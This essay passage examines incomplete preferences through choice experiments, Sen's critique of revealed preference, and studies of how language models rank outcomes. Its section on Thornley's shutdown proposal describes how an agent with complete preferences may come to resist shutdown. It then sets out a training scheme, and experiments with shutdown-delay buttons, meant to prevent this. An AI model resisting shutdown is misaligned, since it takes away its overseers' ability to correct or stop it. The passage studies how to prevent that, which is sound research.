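Halevy and colleagues looked for patterns of random choice that complete preferences can't easily explain, rather than asking people whether they had a ranking. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students in Toronto saw two shapes and bet on which was larger. The experimenters knew the right answer, and presumably everyone preferred a higher chance of the C$30 prize, so the only difficulty was judging the areas.

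A slider replaced the random button and let subjects set the chance of betting on each shape. Subjects also compared each bet with tickets that had a known chance of winning. For each bet, they could name a range of ticket chances for which they wanted a 50–50 draw between the bet and the ticket. One decision from one round determined whether they won the prize.

Suppose a subject is offered a ticket with a 55% chance of winning. She asks for one draw between the ticket and the bet on the left shape, and another between the ticket and the bet on the right shape. If her preferences are complete, she finds each draw at least as good as the ticket. Halevy and colleagues also assume convexity, which means that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them. Tossing a coin between the two draws must therefore also be at least as good as the ticket.

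That coin toss gives her the ticket half the time and one of the two bets, with equal chances, the other half. Exactly one of the bets wins, so an even mixture of them has a 50% chance of winning whatever the areas are. Her overall chance is

0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 50% = 52.5%,

which is lower than the ticket's 55%. She would have to find a lower chance of the same prize at least as good as a higher one. An agent that likes hedging can have convex preferences, so even a taste for hedging doesn't explain her answers. They make sense if she couldn't rank either bet against the ticket and asked for a draw to settle the matter.

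In 53% of rounds, subjects chose like ordinary expected-utility maximisers. But they used the slider to randomise between the two bets in 63% of rounds, or 1,643 in total. Halevy and colleagues divide these rounds as follows:

| Possible reason for randomising | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| a tie between the two bets | 32% |
| complete preferences with a taste for hedging | 38% |
| neither, which suggests incomplete preferences | 30% |

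They regard the 30% as a lower limit, because an undecided person can also make choices that happen to fit one of the other explanations. The figures were similar among subjects who passed three easy attention checks. Subjects also spent longer adjusting the sliders in rounds that didn't fit complete and convex preferences, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

Two pairs of shapes show why accuracy alone can't distinguish indifference from incomparability. One was a pair of squares and the other a pair of rectangles, with almost the same areas. People could compare the squares by looking at one side of each, but had to consider two sides of each rectangle.

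| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the bets | 58% | 55% |
| Gave both bets a 50% chance | 50% | 18% |
| Gave a range for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Choices didn't fit complete and convex preferences | 19% | 28% |
| Median response time | 39 seconds | 48 seconds |

People were about equally bad at picking the larger of the two squares and the larger of the two rectangles. But they were much more likely to treat the squares as a tie and to give a range for the rectangles. Their success rates alone would not have shown this difference, and neither would a button that recorded every random choice as a tie.

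The evidence for gaps is indirect because it depends on the other assumptions. Someone who dislikes hedging and prefers uncertain bets could violate convexity instead, although Halevy and colleagues report that this doesn't explain their results. They also assume that subjects consider each decision separately. The gaps they find are gaps in belief, since one shape is larger and measuring them would show which.

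Charging for the random button can also help separate gaps from a taste for randomising. Cettolin and Riedl measured how much their subjects would pay to randomise. Someone with complete preferences can't be indifferent at every point across a range of chances, so if they choose the draw throughout that range, they must strictly prefer it somewhere and should be willing to pay for it. On this reasoning, a person who randomises over a range but won't pay anything has a gap. However, someone with a very weak taste for randomising would also refuse to pay if the smallest price were too high.

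These methods are hard to transfer to AK's worlds. An experimenter could put a price on the random button, but would also need a series of known options to show that the agent wants to randomise over a range. The calculation with the shapes needs even more, because it relies on two bets, exactly one of which must win, so that an even mixture of them has a known value. A fair draw between the peach ice cream world and the world without Shakespeare has no known value.

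## Whether a button press reveals a preference

An agent prefers A to B in the choice sense if it would choose A over B, and in the ranking sense if it thinks A is better. The two usually agree, because people tend to choose what they think is better. But someone who has to choose without a ranking, like the rescuer who steers towards one of two boats, has a preference only in the choice sense.

If an agent presses some button for every pair of worlds, its preferences are complete in the choice sense. This doesn't show that they are complete in the ranking sense, which also requires the agent to have judged one world in each pair better or the two equally good.

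According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions. People also have preferences that no choice could express. For example, someone who holds a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing, but can't choose between the two.

### Sen and the behaviourists

The economist Amartya Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) criticises inferring preferences from choices, using the prisoner's dilemma as one example. Suppose two prisoners each care only about their own sentence. If both stay silent, each serves 2 years, and if both confess, each serves 10. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 20. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both stay silent because they follow a moral rule against betraying a partner, each serves 2 years instead of 10.

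By assumption, each prisoner cares only about his own sentence and follows the rule because he accepts it. In a button test, a prisoner whose partner has stayed silent would choose 2 years each over freedom for himself and 20 years for his partner. An observer who treats choices as preferences will wrongly conclude that the prisoners care about each other. Sen also objected that this approach discourages economists from asking people what they prefer.

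A behaviourist can reply that a ranking nobody can observe explains nothing further. If we know which button the agent presses, adding that it ranks A higher doesn't improve our prediction. This is a good reply for the undecided agent that always takes A out of habit, since that agent behaves just like one that strictly prefers A.

In other cases, the ranking does affect behaviour. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, sweetening one of them will lead the agent to choose it, but if the agent has a preferential gap between them, it may not. The behaviourist can also count choices made after a sweetening, but then the choice between A and B no longer defines the preference by itself.

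The behaviourist's appeal to observation is also weaker for world states than for groceries, because the offers are hypothetical. We have to infer which button the agent would press from what we know about it, including how it seems to rank things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a behaviourist can treat what people say as another kind of behaviour. But then saying "I can't rank them" is also behaviour, and a record of button presses leaves it out.

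### A rock with complete preferences

A real agent always does something when it faces a choice, so some complete relation will fit its behaviour. Some people use this to defend completeness, but the same is true of a rock, which presses neither button and so counts as indifferent between all possible worlds if we treat running out of time as a tie.

The rock also satisfies the other axioms of the utility theorem. If every world has a utility of 7, every lottery has an expected utility of 7, so all lotteries rank equally. This ranking is complete, transitive and consistent with independence. It also satisfies continuity, which applies only when some lottery is better than another.

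We could equally say that the rock has no preferences at all. Sweetening can't settle whether the rock is indifferent between everything or unable to rank anything, because AK's pattern requires at least one strict preference, and the rock doesn't take A+ over A.

A description of an agent's choices is more informative when it rules something out. An ordering of ten worlds rules out almost all the records that coin tosses could produce, but only because an ordering must be transitive. Completeness doesn't distinguish the rock, the coin tosser and the careful judge, because it holds for all three.

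The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni similarly argues that even if a theorem shows we can describe an agent's behaviour as if it had complete preferences, it doesn't follow that the agent should have them when it compares its options, or that it should decide by consulting them. For example, someone who can't rank two careers may toss a coin and stick with the result. Her later choices may fit a precise ranking of the careers, but she didn't need one to decide, and the fit doesn't show that she was wrong to lack one.

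### Prediction, welfare and advice

The button definition is most useful for prediction. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes two ways people use preferences to predict behaviour. They can assume that something is a rational agent and work out which action would satisfy its preferences, or they can use empathy and imagine it as human. Empathy works fairly well for predicting other people, but it misled people about the weather, which they attributed to gods.

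For predicting what an agent will do, it doesn't matter whether a ranking lies behind each press, provided that the agent presses consistently. A commenter in *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* defended utility functions on similar grounds, arguing that economists can predict that prices will rise when people expect a shortage, even though people only roughly maximise expected utility. But wrongly treating two worlds as tied can lead to bad predictions about what the agent will do when one of them improves.

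The definition is less suitable for measuring welfare. When we say someone prefers X, we ordinarily expect her to think she will be better off with it. But as Sen argued in 1977, people also choose out of commitment to traditions, habits and moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preferences can be judgements about a person's own welfare or the basis of her choices, but not both at once. This is especially clear in a choice between worlds, which affects mostly other people. If someone saves Shakespeare for future readers, for example, we can't infer that she thinks she would be worse off without him.

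Some philosophers define welfare as getting what one wants. They usually exclude wishes based on false information, and some also exclude malicious ones. The button record doesn't include why the agent pressed a button, so we can't use it to decide which wishes to exclude. In the record, an arbitrary press also counts as much as one that expresses a considered wish.

The definition is even weaker as a basis for advice. Someone who asks which career to choose wants help comparing careers, and "you would press the button for law" is only a prediction. If she would have pressed it arbitrarily, the adviser is recommending an arbitrary choice. A record with a cycle might still help her by showing her which comparisons to reconsider.

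### Random choice as a lack of preference

AK's original question was about artificial agents with utility functions over possible states of the universe. One reply in *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* was that such a function can ignore most details. A person doesn't care about the position of every molecule in her ice cream, and an AI could be indifferent to all but five of the variables that describe the universe. This makes the ranking much simpler, but it doesn't help compare two worlds that differ in several things the agent cares about.

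The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes machines, plants and institutions as agents without states of mind. We can reconstruct preferences from their choices without claiming that these preferences describe anything mental. If that is right, Sen's objection matters less for machines, because they have no mental ranking that the record of their choices could misrepresent.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines preferences by what an agent would choose. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random, even if the chances are uneven. He uses "preference" as a technical term, without claiming that this is its ordinary meaning, because he is interested only in what the agent does.

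The button proposal counts a random choice as a tie, while Thornley counts it only as a lack of preference, which could be a tie or a gap. He tells the two apart by sweetening one option. In his example, he chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but he always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. His lack of preference between pistachio and mint is therefore a gap.

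One objection is that an agent can choose at random and still have a complete ranking. Thompson sampling, a standard method of learning by trial and error, is an example. Suppose an agent knows that slot machine A always pays $5. Machine B also pays a fixed amount, which the agent thinks is equally likely to be $4 or $8. Each time, the agent draws a guess about B from its beliefs and plays whichever machine looks better. It plays A if it guesses $4 and B if it guesses $8, so until it has tried B, it is equally likely to play either.

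If A's payment rises to $6, the agent still plays each machine half the time, because $6 is also between $4 and $8. Yet it always chooses a machine it knows pays $6 over one it knows pays $5. These choices have the same pattern as the ice cream choices, although the agent cares only about money and ranks every amount. It chooses randomly because it doesn't know what B pays, and it stops once it plays B and finds out. Sweetening therefore can't show that an agent's values have a gap unless we can rule out uncertainty as the explanation.

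Thornley answered the objection by saying that an agent with a preference would reliably choose the option it preferred, which mostly restates his definition. He added that random choice of the right kind, whatever we call it, makes it easier to train an agent that won't resist being shut down. That is a better defence because it depends on the behaviour's usefulness. But an engineer would still have to check that the agent keeps choosing at random after it has learned more.

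### Training an agent to have gaps

Thornley wants to build agents that won't resist being shut down. He calls each possible life of an agent, up to its shutdown, a trajectory. Suppose an agent with complete preferences ranks a short trajectory and a long one as equal. Any small improvement to the long one will make the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist being shut down. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

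These gaps are much larger than the one between pistachio and mint. Putting raisins in the mint would make Thornley choose pistachio, but making a trajectory better or worse should never make his agents prefer it, or disprefer it, to one of a different length. The agents can still be useful because they have preferences between trajectories of the same length. For example, an agent might try to earn its user as much money as possible in whatever time it has.

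The training method gives the agent less reward for choosing the same length repeatedly, and prevents it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. As a simple example, suppose an agent chooses between a short and a long trajectory twice. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it chooses each length and 0.5 if it chooses the same length again. Since it can't remember its first choice, it has to use the same probability p of choosing the long trajectory both times. The chance that its two choices differ is 2p(1 − p), so its expected total reward is

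1.5 + 0.5 × 2p(1 − p) = 1.5 + p(1 − p).

An agent that always chooses the same length gets 1.5. The maximum is 1.75, at p = 1/2, so training favours random choice.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents with a reward of this kind in small grid-based games. The agents could make a game longer by pressing shutdown-delay buttons. Cullen and colleagues scored them on neutrality, which is highest when every possible length is equally likely, and on usefulness, which measures how well an agent does relative to the length of the game. The agents came close to the maximum on both. An agent that ranks the lengths as tied might also split evenly between them, so the neutrality score alone doesn't establish a gap in the agents' preferences.

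### Forced choices put to language models

Researchers can run something very close to AK's test on language models, because a model can answer thousands of questions about imaginary worlds. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of descriptions from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B", so there was no third button. The answers had no consequences, so the test measured what models say they prefer.

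There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them and chose the most informative ones as they went along. They usually asked each question ten times in each order. They then fitted a model based on Thurstone's, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μx and μy and variances σx² and σy², the probability of choosing x is

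Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it is about 84%.

As models became larger, the fitted utilities predicted their answers better and cycles became rarer. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for an agent that chooses by coin toss. These results suggest that the answers come from something more orderly than chance.

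The evidence for completeness is weaker. *Utility Engineering* defines completeness in the usual way, with ties allowed, but measures it by how decisively a model chooses. A model that ranks all outcomes as equal would therefore get the lowest possible score despite having complete preferences, while one that always makes the same arbitrary choice would score highly without ranking anything. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that greater decisiveness doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or just random.

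Some choices depended on the order of the options. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" when option A was $3,000 and option B was a car, and "A" again when the two were swapped. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as a way to express indifference. If a model answers "A" ten times in each order, it has chosen each outcome ten times out of twenty, so their method records a 50–50 split.

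Averaging over both orders is better than keeping the order fixed, which would record a strict preference here. Mazeika and colleagues also found that averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out answers. They call this strong evidence that the models are expressing indifference. But averaging removes a bias towards the letter A whatever its cause, so that alone could improve the predictions.

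The car example doesn't show a tie either. If GPT-4o ranked $3,000 and the car as equal, $3,001 should settle the choice. Changing the amount to $1,000 or $10,000 shows only that its answers change somewhere between the two. If it also answered "A" in both orders for $4,000, the car would count as tied with both $3,000 and $4,000, which is AK's contradiction.

### Giving models a way not to choose

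Offering a neutral answer can change the results. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that high-level findings from this work didn't replicate when a model was allowed to answer that it was indifferent. A model forced to choose between lives in two countries may produce a ranking that it wouldn't give if it could decline to rank them.

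Khan and colleagues also tested five models on survey questions from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

A neutral answer still doesn't show whether the agent ranks the options equally (a tie) or can't rank them (a gap). *Mind the Gap* (2026) separates the two by giving models four possible answers to a moral dilemma: the first action, the second, "Equal" and "Depends", which includes being unable to decide. But it reports the frequency of "Equal" and "Depends" separately and leaves both out of its rankings, which therefore reflect only the answers that chose an action.

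Models may also fail to answer "can't decide" when that is the right answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a description of someone's preferences and asks which of two bundles that person would prefer. In one follow-up test, two models almost never answered "can't decide" when the description didn't settle the question, even if the description was in ordinary language. They correctly answered every matched question that the description did settle. The models tended to compare the bundles lexicographically, going by the most important item first and using the others only to break ties.

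These questions were about someone else's preferences, so the answers don't show whether the models' own preferences have gaps. But they make it risky to infer that a model has a complete ranking from the fact that it never says "can't decide".

### Sweetening the outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models with something close to sweetening. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checking that each series was in the right order, they kept 100 series. They then asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, making an outcome better should never make the model choose it less often.

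On average, only 59.5% of the series passed this test. The best result was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Yet when models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. So they usually recognised the improvement, but didn't consistently take it into account when comparing the outcome with something else.

The low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* is compatible with this. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list will often be far apart in value, so a model can easily keep them in order, whereas small improvements are a harder test. Ajayi and colleagues also found that coherence did not steadily increase as models got larger. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models with reasoning turned off, the smallest passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Turning reasoning on raised all three scores.

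An agent with gaps in its preferences could fail this test without having any incoherent preferences. If it tossed a fair coin whenever it couldn't rank two outcomes, and each version got 20 tosses, the better version would win fewer tosses than the one before it about 44% of the time. Chance probably isn't the main explanation for the models' failures, because Ajayi and colleagues used the least random setting, and most models' answers for a given pair were nearly unanimous.

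But a fixed, arbitrary rule for undecided pairs can also make gaps in an agent's preferences look like a cycle, as when it takes A over B and B over A+. The models did worst on outcomes about religion and personal freedom, and best on those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues point out that the training texts contain real disagreement about religion and freedom. Either incomplete or incoherent preferences would fit this pattern, and we can't tell which the models have from answers limited to "A" and "B".

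In about 95% of the series, the seven versions helped to predict held-back answers despite the reversals. The figure was 99% for one model that had received only basic training on text, although that model passed the coherence test only 10% of the time. A utility function can therefore usefully summarize a model's choices even when the model doesn't reliably follow the ordering the function implies.

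A single model may also act on more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) forced models to choose between every pair of items in four sets, covering populations, radioactive half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. It varied the order, wording and labels of the options to control for bias. It reports that several underlying orderings predict the answers better than one. This resembles the person whose ranking changes from day to day. But several orderings needn't mean conflicting values. Populations and half-lives have correct answers, so a model might switch between orderings of them because it is unsure of the facts.

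### Testing choices without knowing the right answer

In *Revealed Rationality*, the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) suggests using a model's choices to test its consistency. The test relies on theorems which show that choices satisfy certain axioms exactly when some objective, such as a utility function, can explain them. A researcher can therefore run it using only the model's own answers, without deciding what the model ought to prefer.

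One of his tests uses shopping budgets. Suppose a model has $10 to spend. It buys five pears when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, but five apples when the prices are swapped. Each time, it could have bought five of the other fruit and had $5 left over. If more is always better, the first choice implies that the model prefers five pears to five apples, and the second implies the opposite. No utility function that increases with the amount of each good can explain both choices.

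One way to measure the size of the inconsistency is to shrink the budgets used in these comparisons until the contradiction disappears. Here they must be halved, so the score is 0.5, compared with 1 for consistent choices. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in an earlier study, but on fairly simple budgets with only two goods.

If we assume that more is better, we can't explain the pears and apples as we explained the rock, by saying that the model is indifferent between all bundles, because it would then be indifferent to having more. The button test makes no such assumption, since there is usually no agreement on which of two arbitrary worlds is better.

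Unlike *Utility Engineering*, Andrews does not average over different versions of a problem. If rewording or reordering the problem changes a model's choice, he counts the resulting violations of the axioms against the model, while averaging would turn some of them into ties. Averaging can help to find a general tendency, but someone who relies on a model's answer to one question needs to know whether swapping the options would reverse it.

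Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role for each set of questions, because there is no obvious reason for its answers as a weather forecaster to be consistent with its answers as an investor. This makes it hard to define a complete preference ranking for the model as a whole, since the record of its button presses might combine the choices of several characters it can play.

Andrews says the claim that coherent values emerge in larger models "remains contested", citing the results of Ajayi and colleagues. He also mentions a 2026 study in which Tak and colleagues tested models on all four axioms of the utility theorem, including completeness. They found widespread violations, but fewer when models used more reasoning.

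Passing every budget test wouldn't show that a model ranks all bundles. The model has to buy something each time, and many different utility functions may fit the same purchases. Two of these functions could rank a pair of bundles differently if the model never chose between them, and passing the test isn't evidence that the model has a ranking of that pair.
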